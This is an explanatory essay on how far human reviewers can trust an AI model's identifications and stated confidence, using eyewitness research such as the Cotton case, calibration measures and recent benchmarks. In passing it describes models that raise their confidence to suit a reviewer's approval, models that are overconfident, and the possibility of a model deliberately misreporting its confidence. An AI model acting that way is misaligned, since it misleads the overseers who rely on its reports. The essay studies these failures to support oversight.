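# Treating AI identifications like eyewitness testimony in human oversight

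## What it means to treat a model's answer as testimony

In an eyewitness identification, a person who saw a crime picks someone out as the one who committed it, usually from a set of photographs or a row of live people. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how far such a choice can be trusted, and how much more it can be trusted when the witness is confident. AI models now make identifications too. Given access logs, faces or lines of code, a model names one candidate as the one sought, or answers that none fits, and often states how confident it is. In both cases someone else, the reviewer, has to decide whether to act on the identification.

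### The Ronald Cotton case

In July 1984 a man broke into the apartment of Jennifer Thompson, a 22-year-old student in North Carolina, and raped her. She studied his face so that she could recognise him later, and she helped the police make a composite sketch. Days later detectives showed her six photographs. Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, point out that all six men were suspects. There were no fillers, the known-innocent people whom police include in a lineup so that a guess is less likely to implicate an innocent suspect. The photographs did not include the real attacker, Bobby Poole.

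Thompson hesitated for nearly five minutes before choosing Ronald Cotton's photograph and saying, "I think this is the guy." According to The American Prospect, one detective asked whether she thought so, and she answered that it was him. Another asked if she was sure, and she said she was positive. When she asked how she had done, a detective told her she had done great. At a live lineup soon afterwards, she wavered between two men before settling on Cotton, saying, "This looks the most like him" (Gronlund and Benjamin, 2018). A detective then told her that this was the man she had picked from the photographs.

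By the trial in January 1985, Thompson had no doubt, and the jury convicted Cotton. The Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted prisoners, describes what happened next in its case history *Ronald Cotton*. At a second trial, in 1987, Thompson saw Poole in the courtroom and said he was not her attacker. Cotton was sentenced to life plus 54 years. In 1995, DNA tests excluded him and matched Poole, and he was freed after more than ten years in prison.

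According to The Marshall Project's *Eyewitness Testimony Is Unreliable… Or Is It?* (2015), the jury never learned how unsure Thompson had been. Her words "I think this is the guy" expressed her first-report confidence, which is the confidence a witness states with the first identification, before any feedback or further questioning. Wixted and Wells argue that this was a good guide to her accuracy, because a hesitant first report nearly always means a high risk of error, and that the legal system erred by relying on her later certainty.

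How the detectives asked also mattered. They warned Thompson that the attacker might not be in the photographs, but she assumed they had a suspect because they had called her in. The live lineup then included a man whose picture she had already chosen. A way of asking that points the witness towards a particular answer is a suggestive procedure. The praise she received afterwards was post-identification feedback, which in experiments inflates the confidence even of witnesses who chose wrongly. The praise gave her no new evidence about the attacker, and a rise in confidence without new evidence is contamination. Contamination can also change how a witness remembers her earlier confidence. In 2000 Thompson wrote that she had been "completely confident" when she first saw the photographs. Her initial confidence had to be recorded at the time, because asking her about it later would not have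 recovered it.

Cotton's case is unusual mainly for being well known. *Rethinking the Reliability of Eyewitness Memory*, by Wixted, Mickes and Fisher, cites a review of 161 people whom witnesses had misidentified and DNA later cleared. Trial materials revealed the witness's initial confidence in 57% of the cases, and in all of those the witness had been uncertain at best. Because the review covers only known errors, it cannot show how often a confident first statement is right, but it does support the paper's comparison with DNA evidence. A degraded sample may match one person in four, and the laboratory reports that figure along with the match. If a court convicted on such a match, the fault would lie with whoever ignored the figure. In this comparison, a witness's initial confidence likewise indicates how much weight the identification deserves. Whether a model's stated confidence can be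 used the same way is an open question.

### Six accounts and a leaked file

In an invented case, a confidential file has turned up outside a company, and the access logs show that six accounts opened it in the week before. The security analyst who must decide what to do already suspects account 4, whose owner resigned on Monday. She gives the logs to a language model and asks which of the six leaked the file. The model answers that it was account 4, with 85% confidence. She replies that this fits what she had heard and asks for a summary to send to the legal department. The summary gives the confidence as 95%, although the logs have not changed.

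*Digital Forensics in the Age of Large Language Models* (2025) describes an investigation at a cybersecurity firm in which a model's case summary falsely linked an employee to a foreign contact. The model based the link only on the context of a harmless conversation log.

| Role | Cotton case | Leaked file | Where the fit is loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witness | Thompson | The model | The model did not see the leak; it reads records that the reviewer can read too |
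| Lineup administrator | The detectives | Whoever writes the prompt | Often the reviewer herself |
| Suspect | Cotton | Account 4 | The prompt may or may not reveal the suspicion |
| Fillers | None in the photographs; the other men in the live lineup | Accounts known to be innocent | The list has none |
| Jury | The jurors | The reviewer | The reviewer can read the whole exchange; the jurors heard only its end |

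The lack of fillers is a serious gap. Nobody has cleared accounts 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6, so the list resembles the photographs that Thompson saw. A pure guess would still implicate a real colleague, and no choice on the list would reveal that it was a guess.

The analyst is both lineup administrator and jury, which causes a different problem. Wixted and Wells describe a lineup as an experiment, with the police as experimenters who hold a hypothesis about who did it. If the analyst writes her own hypothesis into the prompt and then treats the model's answer of "account 4" as confirmation, she has counted her suspicion twice.

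### A weak sense of "testimony"

Philosophers have reasons to resist calling a model's answer testimony, since testimony ordinarily involves a speaker who asserts something and takes responsibility for it. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a model trained on text inherits traces of that practice without the standing of someone who testifies. That seems right, but the comparison with eyewitnesses requires only that an answer serve as evidence and that its worth depend on how somebody obtained it. A model's answer can change when the questioner mentions what she expects, whereas a thermometer's reading doesn't. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) relates human suggestibility to the finding that just asking a model "Are you sure?" often leads it to change its answer.

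Eyewitness research also assumes an honest witness. Cross-examination can expose a liar, but it works poorly on someone who is sincerely mistaken, so psychologists turned to the conditions of the first test. Their findings would not apply to a model that had learned to misreport its confidence on purpose.

Parts of this comparison have appeared before. In law, Andrea Roth's *Machine Testimony* starts from the safeguards that courts apply to human assertions and argues that juries need better ways to judge a machine's credibility. Beety's *Considering "Machine Testimony"* applies Roth's work to face recognition software and its effect on eyewitness identifications. In philosophy, Šekrst's *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) applies two conditions from the theory of testimony, reference and causation, to what models output about their own minds.

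Work in psychology comes closer to the eyewitness comparison. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, compare confidence in people and models at length but do not discuss lineups or investigations. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports memory experiments in which corrective feedback lowered models' stated confidence, but the drop was unrelated to whether individual answers were right. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* reports an experiment with the roles reversed, in which a chatbot asked misleading questions of people who had watched a video of a crime. They formed over three times as many false memories as a control group.

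These are all partial precedents. No published work appears to have tested whether the eyewitness findings on first reports, suggestion and feedback, taken together, hold for a model's identifications.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Suppose a model has made 200 identifications, and all have since been checked. For 100 of them, the stated confidence was 90%, and 70 were right. For the other 100, it was 60%, and 60 were right. A reviewer can accept the 60% as stated, but the 90% is 20 points too high. The average of the two gaps, weighted by the number of cases behind each, is 10 points. Researchers call this average the expected calibration error.

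Discrimination is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, regardless of the exact percentages. For example, a model might make three right identifications, with stated confidence of 95%, 90% and 70%, and two wrong ones, at 80% and 60%. There are six ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, and the right answer has the higher confidence in all of them except 70% against 80%. The resulting fraction, 5/6 or about 0.83, is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Perfect separation gives an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5 on average. Halving all five percentages would change the calibration considerably but leave the AUROC at 0.83.

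A model can have good calibration or good discrimination without the other. Steyvers and Peters, who call discrimination "sensitivity", show that GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, had an AUROC of 0.778 on multiple-choice questions but was clearly overconfident. A model that attached 75% confidence to every answer and was right three times in four would have perfect calibration and no discrimination. An analyst with forty leaks and time to check ten could not use its confidence scores to choose which ones to check.

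### Three ways to read a model's confidence

The easiest way to find out how confident a model is in an answer is to ask it. Its reply, whether in numbers or words, is its verbal confidence. One prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each tied to a band of ten percentage points. The prompt also displays the model's earlier answer, which can affect the confidence it reports. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) had a Google model, Gemma 3 12B, choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then asked again, in most conditions with advice attributed to another model. The model switched in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was displayed. Seeing the answer also raised the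 model's confidence in it. A confidence rating given with the earlier answer in view is therefore already a second report.

A language model produces text in small units called tokens, and before each one it internally assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) describes how to read these probabilities when the model chooses from a fixed list of options. Each option gets a label one token long, and the prompt ends with a fixed phrase such as "Final answer:". The researcher reads the probabilities of the labels at that point and rescales them to sum to one. For the leaked file, there would be seven labels, one for each of the six accounts and one for "none". If the seven labels together receive 0.80 and account 4 receives 0.60, account 4's token probability after rescaling is 0.60 / 0.80, or 75%.

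Steyvers and Peters report that, across studies, token probabilities consistently distinguish correct from incorrect answers better than verbal confidence does. That advantage now seems to depend on what text precedes the answer when its probability is measured. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) varied only that text, using the answers of five small open models to four sets of questions. Verbal confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702. Token probability scored 0.568 when measured after the bare question and 0.757 when measured after the prompt that had produced the answer.

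The remaining way is to ask the same question many times, each time in a clean session. A clean session is a fresh run whose context holds the evidence and the question but no earlier answers, hints or feedback. If the answer is account 4 in 31 of 50 runs, account 2 in 12 and "none" in 7, agreement on account 4 is 62%. Nobody can do this with a human witness because, as Wixted and colleagues explain, testing a memory strengthens it, so a witness's second identification tends to be more confident than the first whether or not the suspect is guilty.

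Agreement between runs can mislead, because a model may repeat an error for the same reason every time. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed sets of 50 runs on graduate-level science questions with four options each. When at least 80% of the runs of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, agreed on an answer, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. For a smaller version instructed to reason step by step, the figure was 28%. An exploratory check on three newer Claude models from Anthropic found similar overconfidence. A score based on repeated runs also may not measure agreement. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the score is the average verbal confidence of the runs that reached the majority answer, not the share of runs that agree.

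### The reviewer's question

The analyst could have four confidence figures for one identification: 85% stated by the model, 75% from token probability, 62% from repeated runs, and 95% stated by the model after she had welcomed the answer. Which figure should a reviewer see, when should it be taken, and how much weight should it get?

Which measure she should use depends on how well each one tracks accuracy on work like hers, and science questions are a poor stand-in for access logs. As for timing, the 95% figure reflects her own approval but no new evidence. How much weight to give the model's confidence is harder to settle. She would need to know how often this model has been right at 85% in comparable cases, and the base rate, which is how often the true culprit is among the candidates. If the file leaked from a backup that none of the six accounts touched, naming any of them would be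 wrong at any level of confidence, just as picking any of the photographs shown to Thompson would have been.

The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide for American judges, distinguishes between techniques for getting more accurate testimony from a witness and the task of judging testimony already given, and notes that courts necessarily face the second. The analyst can do both. She can open a clean session, leave out her suspicion of account 4 and ask again, which no court could do with Jennifer Thompson. She can also keep asking until the model gives a figure she likes for account 4, so recording that number is of little use unless she also records every earlier run.

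## What a human witness's first statement of confidence is worth

In 2005 the Georgia Supreme Court advised trial judges to stop telling jurors that they may consider how certain an eyewitness is, citing research that had found no correlation between certainty and accuracy. The Utah Supreme Court took a similar position in 2012, and in the same year New Jersey adopted jury instructions that call confidence "generally an unreliable indicator of accuracy". Wixted and Wells, who collected these statements, thought the courts had misread the science, partly because they did not separate a witness's first statement from what she says at trial. In 2017 they concluded that a highly confident first identification by an adult is very likely to be right, provided that the police used a fair lineup and did nothing to steer the witness. They ran no new experiment. Most of the change from the earlier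 findings came from analysing the same kind of data with a different measure.

### Correlation, calibration and suspect identifications

The data come mainly from mock-crime experiments. Volunteers watch a staged crime, often on video, and later look at a lineup. Some lineups include the culprit. In the others, an innocent person who resembles him takes his place. Each volunteer picks someone or says the culprit is not there, and then rates her confidence.

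In the 1970s, researchers scored each witness's response to a lineup as right or wrong and correlated the scores with confidence. A correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one, and the early results mostly fell between 0 and 0.20. The researchers had pooled witnesses who chose someone with witnesses who rejected the whole lineup. In a 1995 review, Sporer, Penrod, Read and Cutler separated the two groups and found a correlation of 0.41 for the choosers, which is conventionally considered a medium to large effect. Wixted and Wells list several later papers that still cite the review as evidence of a weak relation.

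Correlation is also the wrong measure because it can be low even when calibration is perfect, as Juslin, Olsson and Winman pointed out in 1996. Suppose that 50 witnesses say they are 60% sure and 30 of them are right, while another 50 say 80% and 40 of them are right. Both groups are perfectly calibrated, yet the correlation between confidence and accuracy is only 0.22. If half the witnesses had said 20% and half 100%, again with perfect calibration, the correlation would have been 0.82 because their confidence would have been more spread out.

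A calibration curve avoids this problem by plotting the percentage of correct choices at each level of stated confidence. In an experiment by Brewer and Wells (2006), witnesses who picked someone were right 26.6% of the time when they were 0–20% confident and 84.9% of the time when they were 90–100% confident. The correlations between confidence and accuracy were just 0.32 and 0.36 for the two people the witnesses had to identify. Confidence was therefore strongly related to accuracy despite the low correlations, but the most confident witnesses still looked overconfident.

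That left the fillers. When a witness picks a filler, the police know at once that she is wrong, and they charge nobody on the strength of it. Jurors see only witnesses who picked the suspect. In 2015 Laura Mickes therefore proposed the confidence-accuracy characteristic curve, which plots suspect-identification accuracy at each level of confidence:

accuracy = guilty suspects identified / (guilty suspects identified + innocent suspects identified)

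Both counts include only the identifications at that confidence level. Many experiments do not designate anyone as the innocent suspect. In those experiments, researchers divide the number of wrong choices from lineups without the culprit by the number of people in the lineup.

Wixted and Wells give an example with eight-person lineups. With high confidence, 80 witnesses correctly pick the culprit and another 80 pick someone from a lineup that does not contain him. A calibration curve counts all 160 choices, so accuracy is 80 / 160, or 50%. The newer measure counts a wrong choice only if it falls on the suspect. About one in eight of the wrong choices, or 10, would do so, which makes accuracy 80 / 90, or 89%. The other 70 fall on fillers and are left out. A high figure on this measure therefore reflects the lineup as well as the witness. If the police had shown only suspects, as they did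 to Jennifer Thompson, all 80 wrong choices would have counted and accuracy would have been 50% on both measures.

### Laboratory results and police lineups

Wixted and Wells recalculated the results of 20 studies of adults in this way. In the 15 that used a 100-point confidence scale, suspect-identification accuracy averaged 97.1% when witnesses were 90–100% confident, and no study fell below 94.2%. At 0–20% confidence it averaged 63.7%, ranging from 37.5% to 83.3%. About half the lineups included the culprit, so random choices would have scored 50%. Wixted and Wells also obtained the original data for three of the 30 experiments in the 1995 review. In those, accuracy rose from 61.4% at the lowest confidence to 97.0% at the highest, even though the average correlation between confidence and accuracy was only 0.37.

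Highly confident witnesses were less accurate in the fair lineups run by Colloff, Wade and Strange (2016), where they were right only about 86% of the time. Wixted and Wells found no obvious reason for this and took it as a reminder that nobody fully understands what determines accuracy at high confidence.

Confidence is also much less informative when a witness picks nobody. Picking nobody is still evidence that the suspect is innocent, and so is picking a filler, because both happen more often when the culprit is absent. Police often don't record this evidence. In a 2012 survey, 37% of American agencies said they wrote no report of a lineup if the witness had not identified the suspect.

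In a real investigation nobody knows for certain who is guilty, so researchers count how often witnesses pick the suspect and how often they pick a filler. In a fair six-person lineup, a witness who guesses will pick the suspect about one time in six. Klobuchar, Steblay and Caligiuri (2006) studied police lineups in Hennepin County, Minnesota, where 26 witnesses made an immediate and completely certain choice from a lineup of strangers. Twenty-five of them picked the suspect, when about four would have done so by guessing. Less certain witnesses picked the suspect about 60% of the time.

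A larger study by Wixted and colleagues (2016) covered 348 lineups in the robbery division of the Houston police. At the highest of three confidence levels, witnesses picked the suspect 72 times and a filler 17 times. Each lineup held five fillers for every suspect, so witnesses probably also picked about three innocent suspects. That leaves about 69 correct identifications out of 72, or 96%. In a formal model, about 97% of high-confidence identifications of suspects were correct, compared with close to 50% of low-confidence ones.

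These estimates assume that the lineups were fair. The Houston researchers checked 30 of them by giving 49 people only the culprit's description and asking them to pick out the suspect. They picked the suspect 18% of the time, close to the 17% expected by chance. The researchers did not check the other lineups. If innocent suspects had attracted twice as many mistaken choices as the average filler, the estimate of three would rise to nearly seven, and accuracy would drop to about 91%.

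### The signal-detection account

Signal-detection theory offers an explanation of why confidence should track accuracy. Each face in a lineup has a match value, which is how strongly it matches the witness's memory. Culprits have higher values than innocent people on average, but the two ranges overlap. The witness compares the highest value in the lineup with a set of criteria, one for each level of confidence. She rejects the lineup if that value falls below the lowest criterion, and identifies the face with high confidence if the value exceeds the highest.

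In an illustration from Wixted and Wells, witnesses identify 37% of guilty suspects and 2% of innocent ones with high confidence, and 13% of guilty suspects and 9% of innocent ones with low confidence. If half the suspects are guilty, 95% of high-confidence identifications are correct (37 / 39), compared with 59% of low-confidence ones (13 / 22). Confident mistakes are rare because very few innocent faces strongly match the witness's memory.

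A poor view of the crime weakens the witness's memory and brings the culprit's match values closer to everyone else's. If she kept the same criteria, a larger share of her confident identifications would be wrong. Stretch and Wixted (1998) proposed that people adjust by following a constant likelihood ratio rule. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a match value is to come from a culprit than from an innocent person. A witness who follows the rule is highly confident only when the ratio is at least, say, 20 to 1, however good her memory is, so she has to demand a stronger match when her memory is worse.

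The simplest version of the model shows how much stronger. Suppose match values follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0 for innocent people and d′ for culprits, so that d′ measures the strength of the memory. The likelihood ratio at match value x is exp(d′x − d′²/2), which equals 20 when x = (ln 20)/d′ + d′/2. The last column below assumes that half the suspects are guilty and that the witness keeps the criterion that suits a strong memory.

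| Memory strength (d′) | Match value needed for 20 to 1 | Culprits who reach it | Accuracy if the criterion stays at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 31% | 98% |
| 1 | 3.5 | 0.6% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 6.2 | Practically none | 79% |

At a d′ of 0.5, a witness who followed the rule would almost never be highly confident, so one who claims high confidence has almost certainly set her criterion too low. Moore, Zwemer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration* that the rule requires people to monitor their own memory accurately, and that adults often do not know how much the conditions of a crime have affected their memory.

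Supporters of the theory accept that the link between confidence and accuracy must break down when memory is weak enough, as Mickes and Wixted wrote in 2021. But the theory does not specify how weak, as Moore and colleagues point out. This makes it hard to refute, because its defenders can attribute any failure to memory that was too weak. A juror also can't use d′ to judge whether a particular witness's memory was strong enough, because d′ is calculated from the choices of many witnesses and she has only one.

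### How the base rate changes the answer

Even a witness who judges her own memory perfectly doesn't know whether the police have found the right man. Suppose witnesses identify 40% of guilty suspects and 1% of innocent suspects with high confidence. The table shows what happens in 1,000 lineups at three base rates.

| Lineups that hold the culprit | Guilty suspects identified | Innocent suspects identified | Suspect-identification accuracy |
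|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (one in two) | 200 | 5 | 97.6% |
| 200 (one in five) | 80 | 8 | 90.9% |
| 20 (one in fifty) | 8 | 9.8 | 44.9% |

The witnesses are equally good in every row, so a confident identification always multiplies the odds of guilt by 40 (40% is 40 times 1%). When the odds start at 1 to 1, they rise to 40 to 1. When they start at 1 to 49, they rise only to 40 to 49, and the suspect is still more likely innocent than guilty.

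The laboratory average of 97.1% comes from studies in which about half the lineups contained the culprit. That share, called the base rate, was 35% in Houston according to the formal model of the data there, and it may be lower in other departments. In one national survey, more than a third of American investigators thought they needed no evidence before putting someone in a lineup. Behrman and Richards (2005) examined 306 lineups from Northern California in which a witness had identified someone. They found no prior evidence against the suspect in 40% of the cases and minimal evidence in another 30%. Wixted and Wells therefore treat the base rate as something the police can control. A department can make every later identification more trustworthy by requiring some evidence before it puts a suspect in a lineup.

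Knowing how confident a witness was also matters more when the base rate is low. Wixted and Wells calculated accuracy at different base rates using data from Wetmore and colleagues (2015). Confidence made little difference when the culprit was in 80% of lineups: accuracy was 98.5% for high-confidence witnesses and 94.0% for low-confidence ones. When the culprit was in 30% of lineups, the figures were 87.7% and 62.8%.

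The proportion of guilty suspects can change again after the lineup. Wixted and Wells imagine 10,000 high-confidence identifications, of which 98% are correct. All 200 innocent suspects go to trial, but 97% of the 9,800 guilty ones plead guilty, which leaves 294 to be tried. The identification is then correct for only about 60% of the defendants jurors see. Under another set of assumptions that Wixted and Wells try, accuracy at trial is 96%. Still, a detective and a juror can have good reason to trust the same confident statement to different degrees.

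### The dispute over the exoneration records

In *Convicting with confidence*, Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues (2020) accept that a first statement of confidence can be valuable. They object to Wixted's claim to a New York jury in 2019 that it matters more than anything else in a case, and to the use of DNA exonerations to support that claim. Wixted told the jury that records of the first test existed in 91 of the exoneration cases, and that in every one the witness had made it clear that she was not confident.

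Brandon Garrett, who co-wrote the paper, had compiled those records himself. The 91 cases are the 57% of 161 trials that Wixted, Mickes and Fisher cite as showing initial uncertainty. Garrett's breakdown is more mixed. In 64 trials, the witness had at first picked a filler, another suspect or nobody. In 15, the witness had said that she never saw the culprit's face. Only 34 trials, or 21% of the total, had witnesses who testified that they had been unsure of their identification. Some trials fall into more than one of these groups, and the remaining 70 contain none of these signs.

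Even where the records mention early doubts, nearly all of the evidence comes from what witnesses remembered at trial. Police had recorded the whole identification procedure in only four of the 161 cases. Berkowitz and colleagues point out that Wixted is relying here on retrospective reports of confidence, which he himself regards as less reliable.

The critics are right about the 70 cases in which the trial records don't show how confident the witness was at first. Some of those witnesses may have been confident and wrong from the start, so Wixted and his co-authors went too far when they wrote that no witness in the 161 cases had been both mistaken and highly confident. The objection about memory is weaker. Feedback tends to make witnesses remember having been more confident than they were, so a witness who admits at trial to having had doubts is probably telling the truth. A witness who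 first picked a filler or nobody gave an even clearer warning than a low confidence rating would have. The 91 cases are therefore good evidence that courts overlooked early signs of error, but they can't show that confident first mistakes are rare.

Berkowitz and colleagues also question whether the lineup is the first test of a witness's memory. They looked at 703 cases in the National Registry of Exonerations that involved a mistaken eyewitness. In 321 of them (46%), the exonerated person had become a suspect because of an eyewitness's memory, for example when a victim thought she recognised him in the street. They imagine a shop clerk hospitalised after a customer punched him. He sees a newspaper photograph of a man arrested for a similar attack, decides that this is his attacker and takes the paper to the police. When he later picks the same man from a lineup with high confidence, the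 police will record a confident first identification, although he had already identified the man from the newspaper.

### Poor views and young witnesses

If people followed the constant likelihood ratio rule, a bad view would make confident witnesses rarer but no less accurate. The studies that Wixted and Wells reviewed mostly fit this prediction. Palmer and colleagues (2013) showed witnesses the target for either 5 or 90 seconds. The short view lowered overall accuracy, but highly confident witnesses were equally accurate in both groups. Other experiments gave similar results after delays of up to nine months, and when the culprit carried a weapon, which draws attention away from the face.

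There was already one exception in 2017. Lampinen and colleagues (2014) showed people faces at different distances, and at the greatest distances only about 70% of high-confidence identifications were right. That experiment used a long series of single faces instead of a lineup, but several lineup studies since then have also found that the link between confidence and accuracy can fail. Moore and colleagues note that these failures often occur when memories are very weak, with a d′ of about 0.57 in one study's poor-view condition and about 0.30 at the longest distance in another.

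How well confidence predicts accuracy also depends on the witness. Berkowitz and colleagues cite research by Grabman and colleagues (2019) in which people who were bad at recognising faces were right only about 60% of the time when they were 100% confident. They also cite evidence that confidence is a poorer guide to accuracy in children under 11 and adults aged 40 or over. Most police forces do not test how well a witness recognises faces.

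To test a poor view more realistically, Moore's team showed a theft in a virtual reality headset to 1,055 people: 485 children aged 5 to 8, 357 aged 9 to 13, and 213 adults. Viewers could look around a park while two men approached a woman and ran off with her bags. The thieves were in view for either 6 or 34 seconds. Each participant then saw two six-person lineups, one with a culprit and one without, and rated their confidence on a four-point scale illustrated with emojis.

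Memory was weak in every group, with d′ between 0.14 and 0.66, and the longer view made no reliable difference. Children who chose the highest level of confidence had a suspect-identification accuracy of about 56%, compared with 50% for guessing. For the older children alone, it was about 70%. In lineups that contained the culprit, 45 of the youngest children's 61 highest-confidence identifications were of fillers.

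Moore and colleagues conclude that high confidence did not mean high accuracy in children or adults. The evidence is strong for children but thin for adults, who claimed the highest confidence so rarely that nobody could calculate its accuracy. The researchers had planned to collect 30 to 40 high-confidence identifications in each condition but stopped early when they saw that this would take years. Adults who avoid claiming high confidence when their memory is poor are doing roughly what the constant likelihood ratio rule predicts. Wixted and Wells had limited their claim to adults from the beginning.

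The experiment also shows a weakness in the measure, which divides wrong choices by the size of the lineup. This is accurate only if each innocent person is equally likely to be chosen. In one of the lineups without a culprit, the youngest children made 120 choices and picked the same man 38 times, when an even split would have given him 20. An innocent suspect who looked like him would have been almost twice as likely to be chosen as the measure estimates. Fitzgerald and colleagues (2023) found that this way of counting overstates accuracy at high confidence, so the true figures for the children in Moore's experiment could be even lower.

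### Low confidence and high confidence

Berkowitz and colleagues agree with Wixted and Wells that low initial confidence may be "a real red flag". It is still only a warning, because most suspects identified with low confidence in the laboratory were guilty (average accuracy was 63.7%). But more than a third were innocent, even though half the lineups held the culprit.

Researchers disagree about how accurate highly confident witnesses are, partly because they use words differently. Wixted and Wells called confident witnesses "remarkably accurate" without setting a threshold, and Moore and colleagues take this to mean at least 95%. When Winsor and colleagues (2021) tested children who had had a good view, accuracy at high confidence was 87% for ages 4 to 6, 91% for ages 7 to 9 and 97% for ages 10 to 17. Winsor's team described all three as high, while Moore's team counts the first two as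 failures. If a court convicted on such identifications alone, 13 of every 100 convicted people would be innocent at 87% accuracy, compared with 3 at 97%.

Researchers also disagree about how to treat confidence when the police have made mistakes. Mickes, Clark and Gronlund (2017), in *Distilling the Confidence-Accuracy Message*, warn against reading the condition "if the procedure was fair" as "only if". They note that even in unfair lineups, more confident witnesses were more accurate than less confident ones, although the most confident were right less often than in fair lineups. A juror who ignored confidence because the procedure was flawed would discard useful evidence. This is a sound argument for letting jurors hear the first statement, but it doesn't establish how far they should trust a confident one, since a confident witness can be more reliable than a hesitant one and still be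 wrong too often to justify a conviction.

Some of the sceptics welcomed the 2017 review. Elizabeth Loftus's experiments had done much to show how easily misinformation alters memory. She and Greenspan credited Wixted and Wells with "important new findings" and significant reanalyses of older ones, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find*. Loftus later co-wrote *Convicting with confidence* with three others.

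*Eyewitness suspect identification* (Lindsay, Wixted and colleagues, 2025), the most recent attempt at a common position, makes six claims about the state of the science. Its six authors describe these claims as an emerging consensus on when a witness's response strongly suggests guilt and when it strongly suggests innocence. They do not regard every claim as firmly established, and they propose further laboratory and field studies. *Convicting with confidence* has four authors, none of whom co-wrote the 2025 paper, so the consensus is not yet complete.

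Lindsay and colleagues hold that the relation between a witness's confidence and her accuracy varies predictably with how the police selected the suspect, how they designed and ran the test, and when they asked her how sure she was. She may be able to describe some of this, but she usually cannot know why the police came to suspect the person they did.

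## What a model's first statement of confidence is worth

Adults who identify a suspect with high confidence at a fair first test are usually right. The equivalent test is easier to run on a language model, because a researcher can ask it many questions with known answers and record its confidence before anyone reacts to the answers. In measurements from 2025 and 2026, models' stated confidence was mostly higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but the difference was often small, and the stated confidence was often much higher than their accuracy.

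The 97% average leaves out filler choices, whereas tests of models count every wrong answer. The fair comparison for a model is therefore the 84.9% accuracy of the most confident witnesses in Brewer and Wells's experiment.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*) had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open problems in geometric analysis, which applies calculus to curved spaces. The model had to choose problems it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving and state a probability for each. It then worked on them for about three weeks. The researchers dropped eight problems that turned out to have existing solutions and five with faulty statements, which left 87. The model solved nine, with computer-checked proofs, while its stated probabilities add up to about 54 expected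 solutions.

| Stated confidence | Problems | Average confidence | Solved | Gap | Problems × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) | 0.477 | 20.0 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) | 0.568 | 10.8 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) | 0.548 | 9.3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) | 0.450 | 3.6 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0.900 | 0.9 |

The last column adds up to 44.6. Dividing by 87 gives an expected calibration error of 0.513, or about 51 percentage points.

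Calibration error can change with the choice of bands, so many researchers prefer the Brier score, which doesn't use bands. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so a perfect score is 0. For a forecast of 80%, the squared difference is 0.04 if the model solves the problem and 0.64 if it fails. The model scored 0.351. It would have scored 0.25 by always saying 50%, and 0.093 by always giving its true success rate of 10.3%.

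Even so, the forecasts helped rank the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it gave at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with little time should start with those 17 but expect most of them to stay unsolved.

Results are better on short questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875 on average. Five models scored worse than that, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which came last at 0.367 although it was one of the newest.

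A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question had a Brier score of 0.105, about the same as the best models. Getting more answers right also improves a Brier score, and the volunteer got fewer right than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini was right 82.7% of the time and could have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence for every answer. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time and would have scored 0.208 in the same way. Varying the confidence from question to question therefore improved the volunteer's score much more than the model's, though one volunteer can't represent people in general.

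The mixture of questions also made good scores easier to get. Some were calculations that nearly every model could do, and others were practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. A model can raise its score a lot by recognising an unanswerable question and stating 25% confidence. An analyst with forty leak investigations needs to know which of forty similar answers are wrong, which is harder than recognising unanswerable questions.

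### Words, token probabilities and repeated runs

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) compared verbal confidence with token probability in four models that answered without step-by-step reasoning, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, token probability separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.80, where 0.5 is chance. Confidence on a scale of ten phrases scored between 0.53 and 0.65, and confidence as a number from 0 to 100 scored between 0.51 and 0.68, so the lowest scores for verbal confidence were barely better than chance.

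Small models can be even worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models with 3 to 9 billion parameters that state nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. On the same questions, simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity reached AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8. The models therefore held usable information about their own errors, but their stated confidence didn't reflect it.

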